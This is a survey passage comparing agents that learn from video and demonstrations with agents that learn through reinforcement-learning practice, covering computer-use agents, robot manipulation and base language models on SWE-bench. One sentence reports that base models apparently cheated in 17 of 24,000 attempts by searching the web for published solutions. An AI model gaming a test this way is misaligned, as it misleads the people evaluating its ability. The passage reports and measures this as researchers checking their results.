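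In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) used a simpler labeller that infers the action between two neighbouring frames. They trained it, without rewards or human labels, on about 600,000 transitions that an automated program produced by clicking, typing and scrolling on live web pages. On held-out transitions from the same program, it identified 91.7% of actions correctly, including details such as the click position. Its accuracy may be lower on tutorials, many of which show desktop software. The researchers used it to label 53,125 videos covering 69 applications.

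Lu, Xu and colleagues trained a model first on the video data and then on clean human demonstrations. Song and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the video data and gave others relevant examples from it to read at the start of a task. The table shows success rates, except on AgentNetBench, which measures the share of individual steps that match an acceptable recorded action.

| Starting model and use of video | Test | Without video data | With video data |
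|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, video before human demonstrations | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| The same | AgentNetBench | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on video | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on video | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| The same | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| OpenAI o3, given examples | OSWorld-Verified | 21.8% | 24.3% |
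| Claude 4 Sonnet, given examples | OSWorld-Verified | 43.9% | 45.5% |

Video helped most when the starting model knew little about using computers. Fine-tuning on video alone raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of images and text, from almost zero to 13%. The gains for the stronger models are less certain. The gain of 2.5 percentage points for o3 is about nine tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained 3.8 points on OSWorld-Verified, but this could partly be luck, because its official results have a standard deviation of 2.1 points between two runs.

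In VideoAgentTrek, the model with video data had the further advantage of training on 26 billion more tokens than the model without. These included GPT-5's explanations and some extra practice material for locating buttons, so some of the model's improvement may come from them. But the amount of video did matter. The success rate was 9.3% with no video, 13.3% with half of it and 15.7% with all of it.

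Longer recordings may also have taught persistence. When Lu, Xu and colleagues raised the limit from 20 actions per task to 50, the success rate of the model trained on video rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, a difference of only about six tasks, while the model trained only on human demonstrations stayed at 9.3%. The researchers think the video-trained model learned to carry on after early mistakes.

### When bad labels do harm

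Song and colleagues also labelled the same tutorials with a method from an earlier system, TongUI, which uses UI-TARS-1.5-7B to infer the actions. The labels were right 72.3% of the time on their test. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on OSWorld-Verified from 1.9% to 5.4%, but lowered UI-TARS's from 27.3% to 23.8%. On WindowsAgentArena, UI-TARS fell from 18.1% to 12.9%. Noisy labels can thus improve a weak agent and still make a stronger one worse. This may be why VideoAgentTrek's noisy labels did no obvious harm, since its model started with little skill and finished its training on clean demonstrations.

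The actions mattered in the experiments with examples. When Song and colleagues gave o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet only the frames from a relevant tutorial, neither improved. Adding the inferred actions raised their scores by 1.2 and 0.5 points, and adding explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised them by a further 1.3 and 1.1 points. Examples from random tutorials did not help o3. These models already knew a lot about software, so they may have needed specific instructions more than images of someone carrying them out.

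### Agents that practise

Early computer-use agents learned mostly from recorded traces, while newer ones increasingly add RL, according to *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026). In RL, an agent tries a task in live software, and a program rewards it if the result is right. *ARPO* (2025) says this is slow because the reward usually comes only at the end, an untrained agent may never earn one on a hard task, and the operating system takes time to respond to each action. *ARPO* therefore selects tasks that an existing agent can sometimes complete.

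*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* describes another remedy, saving the computer's state partway through a task and having the agent practise from there, much like starting partway through the combination lock. Recordings can also help the agent get its first successes, as they did for VPT.

The table compares the video-trained agents with others on OSWorld-Verified. The figures for the other agents come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

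| Agent | Main training for computer use | Maximum steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek, 7B | Video, then human demonstrations | 50 | 15.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Human demonstrations with logged actions | 50 | 28.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with Watch and Learn | Demonstrations and RL, then video | 50 | 31.1% |
| DART-GUI-7B | RL | 30 | 40.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Human demonstrations with logged actions | 100 | 45.0% |
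| UI-TARS-2 | Demonstrations and RL | 100 | 53.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model, details not public | 100 | 86.0% |

Among the agents with seven billion parameters (7B), the one that relied most on RL did best, even with the fewest steps. The Watch and Learn agent was not purely passive either, because *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists UI-TARS-1.5 as a product of both supervised training and RL. However, OpenCUA-72B scored higher than DART-GUI-7B, so a large model that imitates accurate recordings of people can beat a small one that has practised.

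The gap between 15.8% and 86.0% does not measure the value of practice, because Claude Fable 5 also has far broader knowledge and is better at reading and planning. Much of this would help with office software even if it had never practised using a computer. The table also does not show how far video alone can go, because VideoAgentTrek used only 7,377 hours, less than a thousandth of the collection behind FDM-1, and its score was still rising as the researchers added video. The starting score also depends on the test setup. Lu, Xu and colleagues report 4.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Song and colleagues report 1.9%.

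A fairer test would train one copy of a model on video, another through practice in live software, and a third using both, then give all three the same tasks and number of steps.

High scores also don't mean that the best agents have mastered the mouse. On a newer version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%, with credit for partly finished tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On a modified version of OSWorld 2.0, the earlier Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it, according to the leaderboard site Steel. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface and do a great deal of reasoning to find alternatives to clicking.

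*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked agents' progress through more than 2,800 subgoals and found that misplaced clicks are still a common failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. FDM-1's machine-labelled video worked better than contractors' data for mouse control, among other skills, so recordings might help even agents that already practise.

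## Robots trained on video and demonstrations

To plug in a cable, a person has to push at the right angle and with enough force, whereas a mouse click does the same thing however hard the user presses. A video of someone plugging in a cable shows neither the force nor what the fingers felt. It also contains no robot commands, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper. A robot that makes a mistake may drop the cable or damage the socket, and someone has to reset the scene before it can try again.

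*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot has to drive a screw three millimetres wide with an electric screwdriver. The tip has to meet the screw with less than a millimetre of error, but the robot grips the screwdriver ten centimetres from the tip, so turning the wrist one degree too far moves the tip almost two millimetres. The robot gets a clear view of the screw mostly from a camera on its other arm.

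Most general-purpose robot policies therefore learn from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while software records the commands. The recordings contain correct commands for that robot's body, but each hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's work. Several groups have tried to replace some of this work with video.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2

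In 2019, Schmeckpeper and colleagues trained one prediction model on robot recordings and video of people. The model learned a code for each change between two frames. For robot data, training tied the code to the recorded command, and for human video, the model inferred it from the frames before and after. Part of the code was shared between people and robots, and the rest was separate for each. A robot that planned with this model could use tools after seeing only people use them, and it succeeded much more often than with a model trained on robot data alone.

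Meta's *V-JEPA 2* combines video and robot data on a much larger scale. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. An *encoder* turns each clip into a *representation*, a set of numbers that summarises its content. During training, the network has to predict the representation of hidden parts of the clip instead of their pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

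The second stage used just under 62 hours of teleoperated robot-arm recordings from a public dataset called Droid. The recordings included the gripper's position, angle and opening in every frame, and Assran and colleagues took the change between frames as the action. They still call the data unlabelled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or notes of which attempts had succeeded. With the encoder frozen, they trained a second network to predict the next frame's representation from the earlier frames, the gripper's state and the action.

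The robot then chooses its actions by searching:

1. The researchers give it a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup.
2. The system draws 800 random candidate actions and predicts the result of each.
3. It measures how far each predicted result is from the goal.
4. It draws new candidates close to the best ones, and after ten rounds it settles on one action.
5. The robot carries out that action and takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

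In symbols, the system looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(z, s, a) − z_g‖,

where z is the representation of the current image, s the state of the gripper, P the predicted result and z_g the representation of the goal image. The robot receives no reward and learns nothing from its attempts, so its skill comes entirely from prediction and search.

Assran and colleagues tested it in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task at each lab. The table compares it with Octo, a policy trained by behavioural cloning.

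| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Both systems could move the arm to the right place but had trouble when the gripper had to touch something. To grasp the cup, the robot had to put one finger inside and close on the rim, so a small error made it miss. To grasp the box, it first had to open the gripper wide enough. The individual success rates are rough, since the robot picked up and placed the box more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test.

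Octo had learned from over a million robot trajectories and then from all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2's second stage used only 23,000 trajectories. V-JEPA 2, using prediction with search, therefore beat Octo's cloned policy with far less robot data. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the internet video, because the two systems also choose actions differently.

V-JEPA 2 needed help from the researchers. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Without these photographs, it would have to plan much further ahead, and its prediction errors would add up while the number of possible action sequences grew exponentially. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found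 one that worked. Camera position matters because the system has to work out which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm from an image that often doesn't show the robot's base.

### Physics or appearances

A video model can produce a convincing picture of a hand lifting a cup without correctly predicting what a particular gripper movement would do. Assran and colleagues tested this by giving Cosmos, an NVIDIA video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video, the same planning task as V-JEPA 2. After they fine-tuned it on Droid to predict the results of actions, Cosmos reached the goal position in 80% of trials, but it grasped the box in only 20%, never grasped the cup and never completed a pick-and-place. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

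Part of this gap comes from speed. Cosmos generates whole images, so it took four minutes to compare 80 candidate actions over ten rounds, while V-JEPA 2 compared 800 in 16 seconds. At those speeds, a pick-and-place task of 18 actions takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos might have done better with more candidates, so its failures don't prove that it had learned less physics.

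In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test, training video models on simple simulated scenes in which objects move and collide according to exact laws of mechanics. The models predicted motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data. Outside that range they failed, and larger models and more data did not help. The models tended to copy the most similar training example rather than apply a general law, with colour mattering most for similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. They did better with new combinations of familiar elements, and improved further when the training data contained more combinations.

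If robot models learn in the same way, they should cope with a familiar kind of cup in a new kitchen but not with an object far heavier than any in the recordings. V-JEPA 2's results fit the first half of this prediction, since it handled new objects in new laboratories. Dreamer 4 likewise predicted the effects of actions in parts of Minecraft where it had seen video but no action labels. Neither test changed the physics, for example by using heavier or more slippery objects, so neither refutes Kang and colleagues' findings.

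V-JEPA 2 also predicted distances only roughly. In one reaching test, the correct move was about ten centimetres, but the system gave its best score to a move of about five in the same direction. This error matters little when the arm moves through empty space, because the system takes a new picture after each action and can then move the remaining distance. In all three reaching tests the researchers measured, the gripper ended up within four centimetres of its goal. But driving a screw requires accuracy to less than a millimetre, and a wrong push may knock the screw over before the system takes its next picture.

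### Pictures of the next step

Video can also help a robot that learns its movements from demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The system is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a model of images and text that developers train further to produce robot movements. Its training data included demonstrations on many kinds of robot, first-person video of people doing tasks, web data and recordings of earlier robot policies.

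A separate image model, trained on web images and video, can draw what the robot's cameras should see when the current step is complete. It produces a new picture at least every four seconds, and π0.7 tries to reach the state shown. Ai and colleagues note that, with the picture, choosing an action becomes essentially an inverse dynamics problem. Mirror, the Minecraft system, divides the work in the same way.

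The pictures helped most where the robot data favored the wrong action. In the demonstrations, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from a microwave to a fridge. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical for success.

They also helped π0.7 transfer a skill to a different body. Most of the laundry demonstrations came from small, light robot arms, and none came from the large industrial arms on which Ai and colleagues tested shirt folding. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The people who recorded the demonstrations often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. Folding a shirt requires a series of precise grasps, so a robot can learn some fairly delicate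 movements for a new body without practising them.

Longer unfamiliar tasks needed more help. The robot data contained no examples of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, although similar appliances appeared in the human video and in outside datasets. π0.7 could not do the task from a single request, but it could when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used such sessions to train a second policy to give the instructions, and it worked about as well as the person. In this case the robot could already make the movements, and it learned their order from a person who watched it and told it what to do next.

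Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues warn that the dataset is so large that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

None of these results shows how much the first-person video contributed. Physical Intelligence describes learning from human video as an ability that emerges as robot models scale, which suggests that such video can supplement a large collection of robot data but cannot yet replace it. The company's "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult household tasks, gives more direct evidence that robot data matters. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a standard model of images and text on demonstrations of these tasks, without first training it on general robot data, the model completed none of them and got 9% of the way through on average.

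The diversity of the data mattered as well as its quantity. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Kang and colleagues similarly found that training on more combinations makes new ones easier to handle.

### Practising the same tasks

According to Physical Intelligence's post on an earlier system, *π∗0.6* (2025), it is fairly easy to get a robot trained only on demonstrations to succeed about half the time, but very hard to make it reliable. Small errors lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations do not cover, as they do in driving. The technical report on *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers used practice to solve this problem.

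They began by training a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then on further demonstrations of each test task. After that, they repeated three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to succeed.
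3. The policy trains on all the data so far, with a label on each action that marks it as good or bad.

The label depends on whether the action brought the robot closer to success than expected. Suppose the second network estimates that the robot needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it estimates 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in ten steps, so the *advantage* of its actions is 20 − 10 = 10. If the second estimate is 95, the advantage is 5 − 10 = −5. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the label "positive", and so do all the expert's corrections. The policy learns to predict both good and bad actions, and when the developers run it, they give it the label "positive".

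This method can trace a failure back to the earlier action that caused it. If the robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, it may fail to insert the holder several seconds later. Training the robot to copy its own unlabeled attempts would only teach it to repeat the bad grasp.

The table shows how the same tasks changed when the robot added practice to its training on demonstrations.

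| Task | Successful completions per hour | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Up by 50% | Over 90%, from an already high level |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | More than doubled | Below 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | More than doubled | Over 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Assemble and label boxes | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

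The T-shirt policy practised without expert corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mostly made the robot faster. For the box policy, each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with expert corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose sharply after the second.

Practice could also remove a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

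A robot can learn from its failed attempts, but how much it learns also depends on the training method. When the researchers applied two standard RL methods to the T-shirt data, the resulting policies did little or no better than the policy that had not practised. One of them succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly.

People helped produce these improvements by marking the outcomes, resetting the scenes and correcting some of the mistakes. The policy mostly repeated what it already did, with small random variations, so it relied on the demonstrations to give it a nearly correct way of doing the task.

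### The last millimetre

Xu and colleagues used practice for much smaller parts of a task. They started with π0.6, the VLA behind π∗0.6, and fine-tuned it on one to ten hours of demonstrations for each of four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. The fine-tuned policy could usually pick up the screwdriver or the zip tie, but it slowed down or failed when it had to make precise contact.

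The researchers therefore left the large model unchanged and trained two small networks to improve only this critical phase, which lasts five to 20 seconds. The large model supplies a compact summary of what it sees, called the *RL token*, and proposes a short series of movements ã. One small network estimates the value Q of a series of movements, and the other learns to adjust the proposal. It chooses movements a that minimise

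−Q(x, a) + β × ‖a − ã‖²,

where x combines the RL token with the position of the robot. The first term favours movements likely to succeed, and the second penalises movements far from the proposal. The number β sets the size of the penalty. VPT and Dreamer 4 used similar penalties. Without the penalty, performance on the Ethernet task fell more than when the researchers removed any other part of the method.

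The robot attempted each task 400 to 1,000 times, which took between 15 minutes and five hours of movement. Practice raised its success rate on the screw task from 20% to 65%. It also made the robot about three times as fast in the critical phase of the Ethernet and charger tasks, where it was already fairly reliable.

Practice also made the robot faster than its teleoperators. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the robot's median time to insert the Ethernet cable fell from 228 control steps to 66 with practice, compared with 146 for the teleoperators. At 50 steps a second, these are 4.6, 1.3 and 2.9 seconds. After practice, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration.

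The robot improved partly because it learned a new technique. Before practice, it approached the socket, drew back, adjusted its position and tried again, sometimes several times. After practice, it usually inserted the plug in one movement. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly until it slid in. None of the demonstrations show this movement, so the robot must have found it by trial and error.

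Xu and colleagues compared RL with DAgger to separate the effect of trial and error from that of having more relevant data. For DAgger, they fine-tuned the large model by imitation alone, using the human corrections made during practice. On the Ethernet task, this policy succeeded about as often as the one trained by RL, but it gained much less speed because it was still imitating people. Expert corrections may therefore be enough to make a robot reliable at an easier task, but the robot needed trial and error to become faster than the experts.

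Practice depended on what the large model had learned from recordings. When the researchers replaced the RL token with the output of a standard image-recognition network, the robot completed half as many insertions in the same time. Another method, which used no VLA, failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of practice. But it also chose its movements one step at a time, which makes it harder to connect a success with the movements that led to it, so the missing VLA may not be the main reason for the failure.

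### Copying a robot that has practised

A robot can learn from recordings of another robot's practice. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 by prediction on data that included the attempts π∗0.6 had made during its RL training. π0.7 did no RL of its own on espresso, boxes or laundry, but a single π0.7 model performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 models that had specialised in those tasks. It also completed more work per hour on boxes and varied laundry.

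The researchers then trained a version without any recordings of robots acting on their own. It did significantly worse on all of these tasks, and the gap was largest in completions per hour, which is also where practice had helped π∗0.6 most. A robot can therefore learn to work as fast as a practised robot through passive prediction, if its training data includes recordings of that practised robot.

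π0.7 also had to know which recordings to imitate. During training, each recording came with its length, a quality score from one to five and a note of any mistakes. In use, the developers asked for high speed, top quality and no mistakes, much as the StarCraft agents received the highest player rating during matches. To test the effect of these labels, Ai and colleagues trained on the best 30% of their laundry demonstrations, then the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With labels, the policy kept improving as the researchers added worse data. Without them, it could get worse.

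The poorer recordings probably helped because they contained mistakes and awkward situations. Ai and colleagues say this data made π0.7 more robust by covering more of the situations that can arise during a task. As in driving, a model can learn how to recover from mistakes from recordings that include them.

### What each kind of training contributed

The models learned to recognise objects and activities from video alone, and learned something about what people do next. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict a person's next action one second in advance in first-person cooking videos. They left its video network unchanged and trained a small classifier on the network's output. On average across types of action, the right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. After seeing someone at a sink, it might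 predict "wash sink" or "turn on water". It was less accurate when predicting further ahead, and it sometimes confused similar objects, such as packets of tea and spices.

Every system here needed recordings from robots to turn this knowledge into movement. V-JEPA 2 could make coarse movements and many simple grasps after training on 62 hours of these recordings, with people supplying pictures of the intermediate goals. The Physical Intelligence models used several hundred times as much robot data and could fold clothes and make coffee. These amounts are hard to compare because the tasks and models also differ.

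Practice most clearly improved speed. It increased completions per hour on every task that Amin and colleagues measured, including T-shirt folding, where the success rate was already high. Imagination training had the same effect on Dreamer 4 in Minecraft.

Delicate contact also improved a great deal with practice, but this does not show that it always needs practice. The screw policy had at most ten hours of demonstrations for its task, and Xu and colleagues say that good demonstrations of very precise tasks are hard to collect. More demonstrations might have raised the 20% success rate without trial and error. To find out, researchers would have to give one copy of the policy several more hours of demonstrations and another copy the same amount of practice.

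## Language model agents before and after reinforcement learning

Text on the internet contains many actions that a language model can take itself, whereas videos of people contain no robot commands. Programmers post the commands they typed, the errors they got and the changes that fixed them. A model that learns to predict such text learns, among many other things, what a programmer might do next. A scaffold can then run the commands the model writes.

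Developers usually train these models in two phases. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent, typically with demonstrations first and RL afterwards. Training on demonstrations, or *supervised fine-tuning*, closely resembles behavioural cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that small errors can add up in both. Researchers normally test agents only after both phases, so the scores don't show how much pretraining contributed.

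### Testing a base model as an agent

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found a way to test base models directly, which they call ASAP. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so it often produces malformed output in an ordinary scaffold. Fine-tuning would fix this but change the model that the researchers want to measure. ASAP instead has the base model continue a document that looks like a programmer's log. Each step in the log has three parts:

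1. a heading, under which the model writes its thoughts in ordinary prose
2. a command between two tags
3. the result of the command between two other tags

The model writes the first two parts, then the scaffold runs the command and adds the result. The model continues from there for up to 30 steps, with no change to its weights.

The model gets two kinds of help. First, the log opens with three steps that a post-trained model, such as Kimi K2.5, took on the same task. These steps show how the log works, and they may list the project's files or open a relevant one. Qin and colleagues checked that the three steps did not give away the solution, as longer openings sometimes did. Second, the scaffold gives a hint if the model tries to submit without editing any code or keeps repeating a command. If the model makes the same mistake again, the attempt ends.

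The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests check the result. The table shows results with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts.

| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | Tasks solved in all eight attempts (SWE-agent) | OpenHands, pass@1 | OpenHands, pass@8 |
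|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% | 61.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% | 60.8% |

The best base models solve more than a third of these problems on one attempt and about 60% within eight. They are unreliable, though. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 297 tasks at least once but only 82 on every attempt. A text format and a short program were enough to turn these predictors into agents, so the result also bears on safety proposals that rely on predictors without goals.

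The borrowed steps helped, but the models solved some tasks without them. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% on one attempt without borrowed steps and 33% with three, while MiMo-V2.5 solved 28% and 42%. Borrowing the steps from a different model changed the scores by at most three percentage points. The layout of the log mattered more. When Qin and colleagues wrote the whole log in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs, the two models solved only 4% and 15%. A base model can therefore look incapable just because the format is unfamiliar.

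Qin and colleagues found only 17 attempts out of 24,000 in which a model seemed to cheat by searching the web for the published solution. The projects are public, so a base model could also have read some of the solutions during pretraining, which this check would not detect.

### When the skill appears

Qin and colleagues also tested a model of their own at different points in its pretraining. It has 30 billion parameters and uses three billion at a time. The table shows its success rate with SWE-agent at the end of each stage after the first. Context length is how much text the model can process at once.

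| Stage | What the training added | Context length (tokens) | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better text, including questions, answers and instructions | 8,000 | 10.15% |
| 3 | Data resembling agents' trajectories | 32,000 | 27.30% |
| 4 | Longer context, with more trajectories | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Longer context, with more trajectories | 256,000 | 30.65% |

The success rate nearly tripled in the third stage, when the training data first included agent-like trajectories. But the context length also quadrupled in that stage, and an agent's log of a real software project can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues extended the second-stage model's context for the test, but that model had never trained on such long documents. No experiment separated the two changes, so the trajectories may account for only part of the improvement.

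The share of the model's commands that were valid rose from 80% after the first stage to 97% after the second. It could then operate the tools, but only 36% of its attempts produced a usable change to the code. After the third stage, 64% did, and the model also tested its work more often and got stuck in loops less. These changes could mean that the model had learned how agents work, or that it no longer lost track of a long log.

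The model also learned some skill from ordinary text. Before it had seen any trajectories, it solved one problem in ten with the help of the borrowed steps and hints. During the last third of the first stage, which used only general data, its success rate rose by 2.2 percentage points, while its average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding rose by only 0.25. General text can therefore keep improving an agent after those scores have almost stopped rising.

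For a model of this size, 10% is probably a better estimate of what ordinary text teaches than the best public model's 39%, because the developers of the public models may have included agents' trajectories in pretraining, as some developers now do.

### Trajectories in the pretraining data

A model learns from an agent's trajectory by predicting it, as it would any other recording. The trajectory usually comes from another model's interaction with a real computer, and developers often keep only the successful attempts. If that other model was trained with RL, the learner also benefits from its trial and error, as π0.7 did.

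Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, shows how developers produce this data. The team used several sources:

- Ordinary text about tasks with several steps, which the team rewrote as if an agent had used tools.
- Attempts by models during the team's own RL runs.
- Attempts in artificial databases, where an agent has to find, create, change and delete records. The team collected four attempts per task, about seven billion tokens in all.
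- Searches for the answers to 10,000 questions. To write a question, a program followed a chain of up to ten links between web documents, and the agent had to trace the chain backwards.

The first source involves no new interaction with an environment, but the other three do. The second comes directly from trial and error.

The team had first trained a version of its model on long written solutions to hard problems, without tool-use data. It then gave this version and a Qwen base model the same fine-tuning on agent tasks, and the Qwen model did much better on most tests. Training on written solutions evidently doesn't teach a model everything it needs to work with tools, since adding tool-use data to pretraining closed much of the gap. The new version matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. It also learned more steadily in later RL and reached a higher score.

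Reasoning data may still help agents. The team compared its model before and after a final pretraining stage that included both reasoning and tool-use data. After identical fine-tuning, the earlier version scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the later one scored 54.2%. The comparison does not show how much each kind of data contributed.

As with the robot data, variety mattered. Trajectories from new kinds of artificial environment improved results more than additional tasks in the existing ones.

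### Seventy-eight demonstrations

If a model already has most of the skill, a few demonstrations may be enough to bring it out. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.5 on only 78 trajectories. Four doctoral students recorded them by working with GPT-5 on software and research tasks, repeating each task until they succeeded. The recordings average 42,400 tokens and include corrections and recoveries from failed steps.

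The researchers tested the result on AgencyBench, a set of ten large, multi-part tasks such as building a chat program. GLM-4.5's average score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%, and fine-tuning on two smaller datasets lowered it.

GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it extensively, including to use tools, so this result does not show that 78 examples are enough to create an agent. The demonstrations also suited the test unusually well. One of the ten test tasks is to build the board game Gomoku with an increasingly strong computer opponent, and an example query in the paper describes almost the same task. If that example comes from the training set, the model was trained on a close match to one of the test tasks.

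The gains were much smaller on other tests of tool use, coding and science, where the average of seven scores rose from about 42% to 46%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than the amount of data, but their results fit the narrower conclusion that a few good demonstrations can greatly improve a capable model on tasks that resemble them.

Qin and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning adds less when the base model is already good. They fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3-30B's single-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.4% to 19.6%, but Qwen3.5-35B's rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%.

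### Does RL extend a model's reach?

RL might extend an agent's *reach*, so that it solves problems it could never solve before, or improve its *reliability* on problems it already solved occasionally. If RL improves only reliability, pretraining and demonstrations determine which problems an agent can solve at all.

Pass@k can help tell these apart. If RL improves only reliability, the trained model should be well ahead on one attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this happens in mathematics. They concluded that RL makes good solutions more likely but adds no new ones.

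Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether this also holds for agents. Suppose a question asks for the nationality of a film's director. The agent first has to find out who the director is, and only then can it search for that person's nationality. If it may search only once per attempt, extra attempts are little help. Zhai and colleagues therefore count both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each, T. They call their measure PASS@(k,T). To estimate it for a question, they run n attempts of at most T rounds, count the successes c, and calculate

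1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all failed. With one success in 64 attempts, the measure is 1.6% for k = 1, 12.5% for k = 8 and 100% for k = 64.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with seven billion parameters, and trained two versions on the same 200 questions. One version imitated expert trajectories built from notes identifying the paragraphs that contain the answer. The other learned through RL, making eight attempts at each question and receiving a reward only for correct answers. At test time, each model could search up to five times per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

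| Kind of question | Starting model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions that required chained searches, the agent trained with RL could solve five that the starting model could not, and failed one that the starting model could solve. The agent trained by imitation gained three and lost seven. RL's lead over the starting model also grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics it shrinks. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands the range of problems an agent can solve when each search depends on the last.

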